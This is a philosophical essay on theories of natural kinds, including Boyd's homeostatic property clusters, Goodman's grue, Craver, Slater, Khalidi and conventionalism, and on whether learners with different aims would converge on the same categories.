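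History matters less for diseases than for species. Smoking can cause lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another, but these are different diseases because different processes sustain them. Jaguars, by contrast, owe their unity partly to common descent. De Canson's condition for sharing a disease is also stricter than Boyd's definition of a kind, though de Canson does not emphasise this. De Canson treats two patients as having the same disease if and only if the same mechanism underlies their conditions. Symptoms can vary, but the mechanism defines the disease much like an essence would. Boyd allows a kind to have members in which some of the mechanisms are not working.

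### From background theories to causal structure

The examples make it plausible that some useful categories fit causal clusters. In a 1991 paper, Boyd argues that useful categories in general must fit causal structure. He starts from a problem he finds in John Locke. Locke thought that nature makes things similar and different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". He also thought that a substance behaves as it does because of the tiny particles that compose it. If every observed sample of some kind dissolves in acid because of its particles, we can expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think its particles are similar. We have no such reason if people drew the boundaries of the kind arbitrarily. Boyd concludes that if kinds were arbitrary, we could not even make sensible guesses.

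The main argument applies Goodman's term "projectible" to whole theories and concerns the way scientists decide which ones deserve it. In outline, Boyd's steps are these:

1. Data give a theory substantial support only if the theory is projectible and it predicts or explains the data. The data must also count against its projectible rivals, and the experiments must guard against any sources of error that projectible theories suggest.
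2. To judge whether a theory is projectible, scientists almost always consider how plausible it is in the light of the well-confirmed theories they already have.
3. Such judgements depend partly on what scientists believe about unobservable things. Two sets of background theories could have all the same observable consequences and still favour different new theories.
4. Scientists can revise these judgements when new data or ideas lead them to change their background theories.
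5. Judgements of projectibility therefore rest on experience, and they make science more reliable only because of the knowledge in the background theories.
6. That knowledge goes beyond the theories' observable consequences, and scientists draw on it by inductive reasoning from premises that are partly theoretical.
7. The best explanation is that scientists already have approximate knowledge of unobservable things, from which they infer what else is likely to be true.

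A chemist who melts one pure sample of copper expects other pure samples to melt at the same temperature. If the sample came in a blue jar, the chemist does not expect all copper to come in blue jars. The two observations are equally good, but the chemist generalizes only from the first because they know that melting points depend on composition, which people had to learn.

Only the last step, step 7, requires scientific realism. Boyd's earlier paper *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) describes realism as the doctrine that scientific theories are attempts to describe real phenomena and that ordinary scientific methods reliably improve our approximate knowledge of them. Empiricists, in the sense used here, doubt that science can give us knowledge of unobservable things. Boyd thinks a sophisticated empiricist can accept steps 1 to 6 and replace step 7 with an idea from Quine. On this alternative,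 background theories are a record of which kinds of induction have worked, and scientists use that record to choose new kinds. They make inductions about induction without needing to know anything about hidden causes.

### Accommodation

Boyd starts from a premise that realists and empiricists share, that experience must always guide our judgements about what to project. He infers that we cannot settle the definitions of our inductive categories in advance and must adjust them as we learn how the world works. He calls this adjustment accommodation, and holds that successful induction and explanation always require us to accommodate our categories to the causal structure of the world.

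Empiricists and realists agree less than they seem to. As Boyd acknowledges, empiricists understand causal structure as Hume did, while realists mean something more metaphysical. If causal structure is only regularities in what we observe, it is hardly surprising that successful predictions need categories that fit it. The claim is more interesting if causal structure includes the processes behind the regularities, but then it needs step 7 or something like it. The argument is also about established sciences. Its second step describes people who already have well-confirmed theories, so it does not directly apply to a young child or any other learner just starting out.

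How closely a category must fit the world's causal structure depends on what people use it for. In Boyd's example, biologists use "gene" to predict and explain inheritance, so convention should settle little of its definition. The definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary, because diners need a workable custom about which fork to use and almost any custom would do.

Many categories combine the two. Legal marriage in New York State requires the consent of both people, and consent is a psychological notion that helps explain how people behave. The law also contains more arbitrary requirements, such as those about who counts as a properly ordained member of the clergy. Boyd expects the way the world is to constrain the part of marriage's definition that concerns consent, but not the more arbitrary parts.

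This principle extends the theory of kinds well beyond physics and biology, but it also limits what we can infer about learners. A category needs to fit causal structure only to the extent that someone uses it for induction or explanation. A caterer needs only a conventional idea of a fish fork. But a historian of manners might use the same category to infer how wealthy a household was and what it served its guests, and would then need to find out what fish forks were actually associated with.

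### Hacking's challenge

Boyd's paper replies to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had objected to the growing habit of treating almost every useful category as a natural kind. As Boyd presents the objection, clusters are held together the way Ludwig Wittgenstein thought games are. Board games, ball games and card games resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, but no feature is common to them all. Boyd quotes Hacking as writing that what puts things into such a family is "not nature but people in concert". If so, a cluster reflects our decisions about how to use a word.

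Boyd replies that causes can hold a cluster together. He argues only that many clusters are not held together mainly by human convention, and leaves open whether others are. If everyone forgot the word "jaguar", the animals would still breed and their traits would still occur together. This seems enough to answer the claim that a category without a strict definition must be a human invention.

This did not fully answer Hacking, who had not quite said what Boyd attributed to him. In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) protests that Boyd took the sentence out of context. He had attributed the thesis, "a little maliciously", to the linguist George Lakoff, and had not asserted it himself. His own, more cautious conjecture was that a great many family-resemblance words group things in ways that depend on social factors, which is compatible with saying that "jaguar" does not.

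Hacking welcomed homeostatic property clusters as the best recent contribution to the theory of natural kinds. He denied that he or the earlier writers he admired had ever cared about necessary and sufficient conditions, so he saw no reason to resist a theory that dispensed with them. But he complained that Boyd had conflated two different ideas. Wittgenstein had deliberately contrasted words like "game" with the names of species, so a theory that worked well for species had no bearing on Wittgenstein's point.

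Boyd and Hacking's remaining disagreements concern how far the theory reaches. Hacking thought that classifying people can change them, which makes human kinds unlike jaguars. He doubted that even "fish fork" is a purely conventional category, since the classification affects how wealthy people dine and what silversmiths make. He also thought that Boyd gave too much importance to induction and explanation. For Hacking, the hallmark of natural kinds is what people can do with them, such as melting metals, breeding animals and growing crops. Learners who do similar things would still have a reason to agree on categories, though perhaps not if one of them only observes.

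### What the theory implies about grue

Boyd did not design his theory for examples like Goodman's emeralds, since grue is a single predicate rather than a cluster, and minerals vary much less than animals do. The theory still implies fairly clearly that "green" is projectible across emeralds and "grue" is not. The chemistry that makes emeralds green does not depend on when anyone first looks at the stone, and no known process would make all emeralds grue.

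The theory also counts against "emerose", Goodman's predicate for emeralds examined before *t* and roses examined later, because no single mechanism underlies the emeralds and the roses. De Canson considers a similar case, an invented disease made up of all cases of cardiovascular disease and all cases of multiple sclerosis. It is not a kind, because no single mechanism underlies both conditions and no others.

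The first step of Boyd's argument also explains how scientists can confirm that emeralds are green without waiting until *t*. Their data only have to count against projectible rivals. The grue hypothesis fits the data, but it conflicts with what mineralogists believe about crystals and light, so they do not have to treat it as a serious rival.

But mineralogists state those beliefs in ordinary predicates. Inquirers could have grown up with a grue-like physics, in which chromium works differently in stones first examined after *t*, as Norton said it would have to. Their physics would fit every observation made so far. Given their background theories, they would find the grue hypothesis plausible and dismiss "all emeralds are green" as an eccentric rival. They would be following Boyd's account of scientific method as faithfully as we do.

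Boyd could hardly object that their observations should have led them to our physics, because his third step implies that even theories with all the same observable consequences can support different judgements about what to project. The two physics do differ in their predictions about stones examined after *t*. Until then, background theories cannot provide a reason to prefer green to grue unless there is already a reason to prefer one background theory to the other.

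Whether this is a serious objection depends on what we want from the theory. The theory explains what makes a predicate projectible, and does so without begging the question. If chromium continues to behave as it has, predictions about green emeralds will succeed whatever language people speak, and people who use a grue-like physics will be wrong. But, like Norton's objection, this doesn't help a learner who knows no chemistry yet, because the learner must already have the right sort of background beliefs to apply the theory.

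Boyd would probably accept this. He argues that no principle of induction has a justification independent of experience, and he calls the resulting dependence on what we happen to have learned "radical contingency". Scientists improve their theories by using earlier ones that were roughly right. The first learners had no theories, only some initial tendency to find certain things similar, such as the innate sense that Quine described. Boyd's theory can explain why learners with a good enough start do better over time, and why a learner with a bad start would correct itself after *t*, but it does not explain why the first learners should have had a good start.

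A defender could say that a grue-like physics is worse from the outset because it mentions an arbitrary date, but speakers of the other language could say the same of our physics, as they could of our colour words. To answer them, Boyd needs the world, rather than our vocabulary, to determine whether two cases involve the same mechanism. Lewis's natural properties might determine this. Critics such as Carl Craver doubt that mechanisms alone can, since human interests may influence where one mechanism ends and another begins.

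### Boyd and the argument for convergence

Boyd clearly asserts the first premise of the argument for convergence, that causes hold some properties together in clusters. He also asserts something close to the second premise, that learners must track those clusters to predict well. His version is weaker because it requires learners to fit their categories only to the causes that matter for their own inductions and explanations, which may be a small part of all causes.

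The third premise, that tracking the clusters gives different learners the same categories, does not appear in the 1991 paper. Boyd's view of reference gives it some support. If jaguars regulate the use of a word in each of two communities, both words can refer to the same kind even if the communities define them differently. That fits Ludwig's example of classifiers who use different criteria and still pick out the same animals. But Boyd's view applies only after each community has a word for jaguars, and it does not show that every successful learner would acquire one. Boyd's third step also gives a reason to expect inquirers with different background theories to sometimes project different things from the same evidence.

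The fourth premise is that human categories are among those that learners get by tracking clusters. Boyd accepts this for only some human categories. It holds for species names and for "gene", and Boyd would extend it to social categories that play a part in real explanations. It does not hold for "fish fork", and it holds for only part of the definition of marriage. A learner could understand a great deal about causes without needing to distinguish a fish fork from other forks.

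## What counts as one mechanism

If mechanisms fix the boundaries of kinds, as Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters (HPC theory) implies, separate learners will agree on kinds only if they divide the world into mechanisms in the same way. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver gives reasons to doubt that they would. He argues that convention plays a partial but unavoidable role in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. If he is right, scientists cannot expect to resolve disagreements about the kinds of psychology or biology by appealing to mechanisms alone.

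### Splitting and merging kinds

HPC theory seems to give scientists a simple way to correct categories. They should split a kind when two mechanisms turn out to produce what looked like one cluster, and merge kinds when one mechanism turns out to produce what looked like two.

Some people with brain damage cannot remember new facts or events but can still learn new skills. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver sets out an argument from such cases for splitting memory into two kinds. The argument is that declarative memory (for facts and events) and procedural memory (for skills) can fail independently, and things that can fail independently must depend on different mechanisms. A natural kind has only one mechanism, so declarative and procedural memory are different kinds. Craver concentrates on the premise that a natural kind has only one mechanism, since the argument fails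 without it.

To follow the procedure, scientists have to count mechanisms, and Craver thinks the count depends partly on what they want to explain. In de Canson's account of multiple sclerosis, the mechanism begins when T cells bind to myelin and ends when nerve signals fail. De Canson asks why it should not begin earlier, with whatever triggers the binding, or end later, with bladder contractions. Craver holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. A researcher who studies bladder problems therefore has reason to include parts that a researcher who studies eyesight would leave out.

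Whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends on how much detail we include. No two people's livers work in exactly the same way, so if we describe them in enough detail, each person's liver has a different type of mechanism. Craver argues that counting only differences that affect what the liver does would not solve this problem, because every detectable difference has some effect, and only our interests can make an effect too small to matter.

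Researchers may also have to choose between the process that started a condition and the process that sustains it. Many years after infection, syphilis can damage the heart in one patient and the brain in another. Sorting patients by infection puts these two together, while sorting them by the damage now in progress separates them.

Craver adds that the theory may lead to a regress, which Slater illustrates with liver cells in *Natural Kindness* (2014). On this theory, two people's liver cells belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains them. We then need to explain what makes the two mechanisms the same kind. If we appeal to a further mechanism, the same question arises about it. If we say that the two mechanisms have the same kinds of parts doing the same kinds of things, we need an account of those kinds. We could avoid the regress by tying each kind to one particular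 mechanism in one body, but then no two people would have the same kind of liver cell. Slater allows that the regress might sometimes end in kinds with essences, but he sees no reason why it always should, because biological mechanisms seem to vary about as much at lower levels as at higher ones.

### One disease or two

Multiple sclerosis shows how the level of detail can change the number of kinds. In the relapsing-remitting form, according to de Canson, immune cells called regulatory T cells repair some of the damaged myelin, so symptoms flare up and then partly recede. In the primary-progressive form this repair never takes place, and symptoms do not ease. Whether these are two diseases or two forms of one disease depends on how abstractly we describe the mechanism:

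| Description of the mechanism | Resulting classification |
|---|---|
| T cells drive an attack on the body's own tissue | Multiple sclerosis is a form of some broader disease |
| Immune cells destroy myelin | Multiple sclerosis is one disease |
| Immune cells destroy myelin, and other cells do or do not repair it | The relapsing-remitting and primary-progressive forms are two diseases |
| The same, with molecular details | There are more than two diseases |

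De Canson does not regard this as a defect. Some medical studies compare multiple sclerosis with other diseases, and others compare its two forms with each other. A doctor may think of a patient simply as having multiple sclerosis until the difference between the forms affects care. De Canson argues that a theory of disease should not choose one level of description, since medicine has not. The invented disease that combines multiple sclerosis with cardiovascular disease would still not be a kind at any level.

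This defence works well where the categories are nested. A learner with one category for multiple sclerosis and a learner with two finer ones can easily understand each other, because everyone who has either of the finer diseases also has the broader one. Syphilis is a harder case. A patient with heart damage from syphilis shares an infection with one group of people and may share a type of heart damage with another, and neither group contains the other. De Canson classifies diseases by the process that sustains them, which makes sense for treating patients, but stopping the infection from spreading would require classifying them by infection.

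### Replies that accept some relativity

A defender of HPC theory can reply that a kind may have several mechanisms. Boyd's definition allows this, and several processes together keep the traits of a species clustered. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), which Craver co-wrote, proposes that networks of mutually reinforcing mechanisms at several levels sustain psychiatric disorders. Low mood can disturb sleep, for example, and poor sleep can lower mood further. A psychiatrist who found both processes in depressed patients could still count depression as one disorder. The paper describes such disorders as objective features of the causal structure of the mind and brain. But researchers still have to decide which processes belong to the network, so Craver's question about where a mechanism ends applies to the network too.

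Boyd may never have meant natural kinds to be independent of human interests. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015), in *Scientific kinds*, quote a later paper in which he locates natural kinds in the way our practices engage with the world, not in the world outside those practices. On this reading, Boyd already accepted the feature of his theory that Craver describes. But the theory then no longer implies that learners with different practices will find the same kinds.

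The philosophers Yukinori Onishi and Davide Serpico argue that any theory that bases kinds on causes will make those kinds partly relative to interests, but they do not conclude that kinds are unreal. People choose their purposes, but the world determines which classifications serve those purposes well, so the result is pluralism, not arbitrary classification.

Onishi and Serpico do think this position has a drawback if we treat all such classifications as equally natural. In Japan, Echizen crab and Matsuba crab differ greatly in taste and price, but they belong to the same species, and their names show where boats landed them. The distinction rests on facts and helps buyers. Onishi and Serpico suggest that when people still say it is not a real difference, they mean that it serves a very particular purpose. A theory that counted the brand and the species as equally natural would leave out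 this contrast. The contrast also matters for convergence, because learners with many different purposes could use the species category, while few besides traders and diners would use the brand.

### Stable clusters without mechanisms

Slater removes mechanisms from the definition of a kind. He argues that a kind is useful for prediction because its cluster of properties is stable, and that a mechanism is only one way to achieve stability. A mechanism does not always produce stability. For example, a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady only while it has power, so we cannot infer a steady temperature just from the presence of a thermostat.

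Slater also doubts that a mechanism is always necessary. *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are fruit fly species so alike that biologists at first took them for one. They do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot keep them similar to each other. They share ancestors, but Slater thinks that inherited traits may persist simply because nothing has disturbed them, which is hardly a homeostatic mechanism.

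His definition makes the comparison with a clique of friends more exact. Suppose that a kind's cluster consists of the properties *P*, *Q*, *R*, *S* and *T*. Let *C* stand for having a good many of them, and let *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on stand for having particular smaller selections, such as *P*, *Q* and *R*. The cluster is stable if, for many of these selections and for anything *x*,

□[(*C*₁*x* ⇒ *Cx*) ∧ (*C*₂*x* ⇒ *Cx*) ∧ …].

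The arrow means that having the selection makes having the cluster probable. The box means that these probabilities would still hold if circumstances were different in any relevant way. The definition doesn't specify how long an individual must keep its properties. A protein can belong to a kind whose properties reliably occur together while it has its shape, even if it loses that shape when heated.

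Relevance depends on the field of inquiry. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange about a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A. This is apparently because none of the small band who crossed from Siberia carried the gene variant for type B. The generalisation might have been false if the migrants had been slightly different. An emergency doctor can ignore that possibility and consider only what might have happened if, say, the transfusion had begun sooner. The generalisation is stable enough for medicine, though a historian of migration might need to treat it as an accident. Slater acknowledges that interests therefore enter his theory too.

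The planthopper, a small jumping insect, presents a difficulty for Slater. In 2013 Burrows and Sutton described tiny gears on the hind legs of a young planthopper, which synchronise the legs when it jumps. Onishi and Serpico point out that someone who found the gears in one young planthopper could reasonably expect them in others, because so complex a feature must have some genetic, developmental or evolutionary explanation. Slater's definition does not support this expectation, because it refers only to properties that cluster. Even if the known properties of planthoppers form a stable cluster, a newly discovered property may not belong to it.

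Slater could appeal to past experience. Animals that share many known traits have usually turned out to share others, and a learner could rely on this record without any theory of causes. With a long enough record, the learner might even discover that complex organs are a better basis for generalising than injuries. But a biologist who understood how insects develop could reach the same conclusion from far fewer cases.

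### Kinds as causes of many properties

In *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (2015), the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi keeps causes in the theory but does not require a mechanism that holds the cluster steady. In his account, a kind has one or more core properties, which cause a series of derivative properties. If we draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a kind is a node with many arrows leading from it.

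Lemeire (2020), in *The causal structure of natural kinds*, explains the theory with Khalidi's example of polymers, materials made of long chains of repeating molecular units. The chains tend not to pack evenly, so the material is at most partly crystalline, which makes it stronger and more rigid. The chains also make it viscous and prevent it from becoming a gas. Being made of long chains is therefore the core property, and the others derive from it.

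Khalidi argues that scientists want to know why properties go together, which correlations alone don't explain. If we know only that a particular yellow colour, lustre and malleability go with a melting point of 1337 kelvins, we can infer the melting point from the other properties, or the reverse. To learn why they go together, we have to discover the core of gold, which Khalidi identifies as atomic number 79 plus one of the few mass numbers at which the atoms last long enough to have gold's other properties.

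Lemeire agrees with Slater that stable clusters are enough to account for prediction, but argues that they are not enough to account for explanation. Saying that a material is a polymer helps explain why it will not become a gas, because its long chains prevent it from doing so. If a material will not become a gas, someone might infer just as reliably that it is viscous, but the inference would not explain the viscosity.

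Core properties can be hard to identify. Uranium-238 decays into thorium-234, so the atomic number of the resulting thorium is an effect of an earlier process. Onishi and Serpico ask whether this makes atomic number a derivative property, which would leave thorium without a core. Khalidi allows core properties to have causes, so he could answer that atomic number is core because it causes thorium's other properties. But then someone has to decide where thorium's part of the causal chain begins.

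The number of kinds can also depend on how we draw the diagram. Suppose that property *Q*₁ causes *P* when it occurs with either *Q*₂ or *Q*₃. We can draw one node for "*Q*₁ with *Q*₂ or *Q*₃", or two nodes, one for *Q*₁ with *Q*₂ and another for *Q*₁ with *Q*₃. The diagrams contain the same information, but the first suggests one kind and the second two. Onishi and Serpico conclude that Khalidi's looser notion of causal structure still faces the problems Craver raised.

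### Kinds that science recognises

Ereshefsky and Reydon object that HPC theory fits scientific practice badly. Their first example is the way microbiologists most commonly define species. Microbiologists first build a family tree from a chosen genetic marker. They then look for organisms whose DNA is at least about 70% similar, as measured by how well strands from different organisms bind together, and compare as many observable traits as possible. They use this method to produce stable groups that other microbiologists can identify, and it requires no assumptions about mechanisms.

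Biologists classify many genes partly by what they do, which is another problem for the theory. Different DNA sequences can do the same job, and a sequence that works as a gene in one species can have a counterpart in another that does nothing. Genes of one kind may therefore not share a cluster of structural properties.

HPC theory also focuses on similarities, but species have persistent differences too, such as those between males and females or between caterpillars and butterflies. Boyd suggested including conditional properties in the cluster, such as a duck having a green head if it is male. Ereshefsky and Reydon reply that no biological mechanism supports the claim that a particular female duck would have had a green head if she had been male. A defender might do better to say that one developmental process can produce both the differences and the similarities.

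The theory may also admit kinds that science rejects. If two separate lineages produced very similar organisms, they would be one species given Boyd's emphasis on shared properties, but the main schools of taxonomy would count two because they aim to identify branches of the tree of life. The same conflict arises when a population has just split off and its members still look like their relatives.

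The microbe case is good evidence that HPC theory misdescribes what some scientists are trying to do, but weaker evidence that their categories do not follow causal clusters. Ereshefsky and Reydon say there is no theoretical reason for the 70% threshold, which is merely the point at which genetic and observable similarities tend to coincide. But if there were clusters, we would expect to find a threshold at that point, whether or not microbiologists cared about their causes.

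Ereshefsky and Reydon would judge kinds by the classificatory programs that produce them. A program consists of rules for sorting things, aims that justify the rules, and the resulting classifications. Its kinds are natural if it passes three tests:

- The sorting rules serve the program's aims.
- Either the rules or the aims are open to empirical testing.
- The program does better than its rivals at producing new or extended classifications that succeed empirically.

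Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, shows why they need the last test. The theory was testable, but it failed.

### Grue-like mechanisms

According to HPC theory, "green" is projectible across emeralds because the same mechanism makes them all green. But if how we count mechanisms depends on how we describe them, someone could invent a description under which the same mechanism makes them all grue.

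Emeralds and aquamarines are both varieties of the mineral beryl. Chromium makes emeralds green, and iron makes aquamarines blue. Let a stone have "chromiron colouring" if and only if chromium colours it and it is examined before *t*, or iron colours it and it is not examined before *t*. Every chromium-coloured emerald examined so far has chromiron colouring. A speaker who regarded chromiron colouring as one mechanism could follow the rule about merging and put those emeralds in the same kind as any aquamarines first examined after *t*.

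We cannot show that chromiron colouring is two mechanisms just by saying that chromium and iron are different parts, because the same question arises about the parts. A speaker could also have a word that covered chromium in stones examined before *t* and iron in the rest. Goodman's puzzle therefore recurs at every level of Craver's regress, and the notion of a mechanism cannot block it without support from something like Lewis's natural properties.

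De Canson's limit on relativity also depends on a judgement about which parts and activities are really alike. Speakers could have one word for both myelin and arteries, and another for whatever goes wrong with each. They could then describe a single mechanism that underlies multiple sclerosis, cardiovascular disease and no other disease. We can reasonably dismiss their description as contrived, but only by relying on that judgement.

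Goodman's puzzle differs from Craver's. Doctors who count one form of multiple sclerosis and doctors who count two can make the same predictions about every patient if they know the same details. People who project "green", however, predict different colours from people who project "grue". A learner can therefore accept that the level of description depends on one's interests without having any reason to take grue seriously.

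The alternatives to HPC theory do not remove the puzzle. Khalidi says he does not try to explain why we can project from "emerald" to "green" but not to "grue". On Slater's theory, a cluster that includes grue is stable only if emeralds first examined after *t* would also be grue. Like Boyd's theory, Slater's gives the right verdict if chromium keeps working as it has, but it does not help a learner reach that verdict before *t*. A program that classified stones as grue could pass the first two of Ereshefsky and Reydon's tests, and the third would not help until *t*.

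### The same correlations, different causes

Two learners could test the same materials and record the same correlations among viscosity, strength, rigidity and the inability to become a gas, but explain them differently. One might attribute these properties to long molecular chains. The other might think small molecules are clinging together in large clumps, as many chemists believed about rubber in the early twentieth century.

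Boyd's theory implies that a learner who thinks polymers are long chains and one who thinks they are clumps will agree about typical samples but may disagree about unusual ones. The first would accept a soft sample as a polymer if it had long chains, while the second would look for clumps. Their disagreement is about facts, so experiments could resolve it. If both descriptions were true and differed only in detail, as with the two forms of multiple sclerosis, no experiment could show that either learner had the wrong number of kinds.

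We should expect the most agreement if Slater is right. The learners have found the same cluster, and it is the same kind for both if they treat the same changes in circumstances as relevant. Their beliefs about causes would still affect how stable they thought the cluster was. The learner who believed in clumps might expect the material to lose its unusual properties after a chemical treatment that weakened the attraction between molecules, while the other would expect it to keep them. They could make identical predictions until someone tried the treatment.

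On Khalidi's theory, the learners may pick out the same materials but disagree about what makes them a kind, because each treats a different property as the core one. Better evidence about causes should lead them to agree on the core property, except where the evidence supports several equally accurate causal diagrams.

In Ereshefsky and Reydon's account, agreement depends on the learners' aims. If both want only stable groups that others can identify, they can adopt the same sorting tests, as microbiologists do, and agree without sharing any view about causes. If both want to explain why the materials behave as they do, they have rival programs, and the more successful program should eventually replace the other.

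Even if the learners grouped the same samples together, they might therefore not have the same category in Khalidi's sense. To find out, someone would also have to intervene, for instance by breaking the long chains into short pieces, and see whether both learners still called the result a polymer.

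## Whether inquirers with other aims would sort differently

Conventionalists give people's interests a much larger role in classification than Craver does. They believe that no classification is privileged by nature. If they are right, inquirers with different aims have no common set of kinds to discover, and any agreement between them must have another source. Other philosophers think that there are several good classifications in nature, or that a good classification is one that suits many different inquirers. These views imply different levels of agreement between inquirers with different aims.

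### Weak and strong conventionalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of conventionalism. Weak conventionalists think our present classifications probably do not match nature's divisions, usually because they doubt science can find them. The encyclopedia traces this doubt to Locke, though scholars disagree about how to read him. Locke apparently thought that if species had real essences, these would lie in the minute structure of bodies, which no one in his time could observe. He also expected gaps between real species, but saw only gradual transitions between the sorts of things people had named.

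Strong conventionalists think there are no natural divisions for inquirers to discover. In their view, scientists construct the chemical elements much as a society constructs the roles of men and women, and things count as similar only because of the social function of our concepts. The sociologist Steve Woolgar wrote that "there is no object beyond discourse".

Locke's doubts are much weaker in chemistry now that chemists can count the protons in an atom and find no intermediate cases between neighbouring elements. Biologists still find gradual transitions between species, but these are a problem only for someone who expects natural kinds to have sharp boundaries, which cluster theorists do not. A weak conventionalist today would therefore need new grounds for doubt in each science. Even if the doubts were justified, separate learners might still agree, because learners with the same limitations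 tend to make the same mistakes.

The philosopher André Kukla distinguished several meanings of the claim that people construct scientific facts. Scientists may make their own samples, as chemists do when they purify a substance. People's beliefs may cause a fact, as when a rumour that a bank is failing starts a run on it. Or a fact may consist in people's conventions, as the rules of etiquette do. Only the claim about conventions amounts to strong conventionalism. The other two do not support it, and a chemist who purifies copper, for example, does not choose its melting point.

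Hacking, who thought that people do construct many categories, also rejected the strong view. He compared two recently invented categories. Reports of "satanic ritual abuse" led to a long investigation in Britain in the 1990s, which found no evidence for any of the charges. The category "child abuse" dates from discussions among paediatricians in Denver in 1961, but investigators did find children to whom it applied. An invented category can therefore still have a basis in the world.

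### Lilies and promiscuous realism

The philosopher of biology John Dupré agrees with conventionalists that people's interests determine which classification they use, but he thinks that a great many classifications are natural. He calls this position promiscuous realism. He argues that the world is so complex that people can sort it in countless cross-cutting ways, each of which is legitimate for some purpose and reflects properties that things really have.

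Lilies are one of his examples. Florists sell calla lilies and canna lilies, neither of which belongs to *Lilium*, the genus of true lilies. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, which florists would not do, but have since moved both to another family. Vets need a different grouping, because true lilies and daylilies can destroy a cat's kidneys, whereas calla lilies mostly irritate its mouth. Each grouping supports predictions that matter to the people who use it.

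Dupré finds the same variety within biology, where taxonomists who define species differently sort some organisms differently. Robert Wilson, in *Promiscuous Realism*, replies that an integrated conception of species is a real alternative to this pluralism. Boyd's theory, which combines interbreeding with common descent, could provide such a conception for jaguars, but less easily for asexual organisms or newly separated populations.

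If Dupré is right, agreement between separate learners depends on their aims. Two florists who had never met might both put calla lilies with true lilies, because both care about large, elegant flowers. A florist and a vet would sort them differently however much each knew about plants. But pluralism does not predict how often different aims lead to different groupings, as they do for lilies but often do not for jaguars.

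### Kinds that change when people classify them

People, unlike lilies, react to what others call them, and Hacking thought this makes many human kinds different from the kinds of physics. He called the process a looping effect, and Tsou (2025) describes it as a causal feedback loop. Experts define a kind of person, the people they classify change in response, and the experts then have to revise their definition. Hacking also spoke of "making up people", because a new classification can give people a new way to understand themselves.

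*Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* illustrates the idea by contrasting quarks, which cannot learn what physicists think about them, with patients diagnosed with multiple personality disorder. These patients can learn what psychiatrists think about the disorder, and they often come to behave as the diagnosis describes, which seems to confirm it. Classification can also change things that cannot understand how they are classified. When doctors classify a bacterium as dangerous, they use antibiotics against it, and the strains that survive may not fit the old description.

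Looping is a problem for Boyd because he wants categories to fit the causal structure of the world, and here that structure depends partly on the categories. He replies that realists can accept such effects, however large, because they disagree with their opponents about how classifications affect the world, not about how much. Boyd calls social practices "metaphysically innocent", meaning that adopting a theory or a classification alters the world only through ordinary causes. A diagnosis, for example, may change a patient through what doctors advise, what the patient reads and how relatives react. Boyd contrasts this with the view he finds in Thomas Kuhn, that chemists help to create the causal properties of atoms by adopting a theory about them. Boyd thinks that chemists with a different theory might build different laboratories, but that atoms would behave the same way.

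Boyd does not defend this principle in full, but he argues that the established sciences all rely on it and that no one could coherently give it up for social science alone. Someone who did might have to say that historians create causal connections between past events by writing about them.

Boyd gives two reasons for doubting that looping makes human kinds too changeable to study, a worry that remains even if looping involves only ordinary causes. First, the categories historians use today cannot affect people who died long ago. Second, anyone who thinks looping undermines social knowledge in general would have to show that it undermines, for instance, what economists know about how unemployment affects wages.

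Later writers have tried to say more exactly what is unusual about these kinds. *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds* (Hauswald 2016) treats them as clusters of causally related properties that change over time, which fits Boyd's reply. *Capricious kinds* (Laimann 2017) argues that their members often behave in ways that existing theories do not predict, though they are not especially unstable. Laimann attributes this to the way many human kinds combine a base kind with a social status. A psychiatric diagnosis, for example, may refer to something happening in the patient and also bring treatment, benefits or stigma.

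If learners do not influence the people they study, looping gives them no reason to disagree, since they all classify the same people. But if one learner publishes its categories and people begin to fit them, a later learner will find a real cluster and agree with the first learner, partly because the first helped to create that cluster. Their agreement would be weak evidence for convergence, even if neither had seen the other's work. Two learners who study societies with different diagnoses may also find different clusters, and both may be right.

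### The coordination argument

Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, argues that realists face a problem even in chemistry, where the things that scientists classify do not answer back. By realism she means the view that there are facts about which kinds are natural, and that these facts do not depend on human aims, concepts or abilities. Her argument has four premises:

1. Philosophers learn which kinds are natural mainly from the categories of mature sciences.
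2. Those categories depend partly on what scientists want to predict and explain, so scientists with other priorities would have had other categories.
3. If realism is true, the natural kinds do not depend on anyone's priorities.
4. Realists cannot point to anything that would have given scientists the priorities that lead to the natural kinds.

The conclusion is that if realism is true, scientific categories would match the natural kinds only by luck, and realists have little reason to think they do.

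The second premise is plausible because any two individuals differ in some way, so anyone who groups them together must treat some features as more important than others. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent, and each classification suits the patterns its users want to explain.

Chemistry is a less obvious example because chemists all use the same periodic table. Atoms of one element can have different numbers of neutrons and therefore different weights. Chemists define the elements by the number of protons alone, which suits their interest in how substances change into one another. Hendry (2010) suggests in *The elements and conceptual change* that chemists might have used weight as well if early chemists had been more interested in reaction speeds. Deuterium, which is hydrogen with an extra neutron, often reacts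 several times more slowly than ordinary hydrogen.

Hendry's imagined chemists would classify elements in a way fairly close to ours. Each of their elements would fall entirely within one of ours, just as the two forms of multiple sclerosis fall within one disease, so the two groups could easily translate each other's textbooks. They would also have little reason to divide the heavier elements, because an extra neutron hardly changes how fast lead reacts. In a more radical example, Franklin-Hall imagines scientists who care only about how materials behave in a centrifuge. They might classify materials by density, which would separate diamond from graphite, although both are carbon, and group each with materials that contain no carbon.

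Realists might deny the fourth premise by arguing that success corrects scientists' priorities as well as their theories. Franklin-Hall answers with two imaginary scientists. One wants to explain every detail of every individual, and may need kinds with only one member. The other cares only about the coarsest patterns and uses much broader categories than ours. Both succeed by their own standards, so neither has a reason to change priorities.

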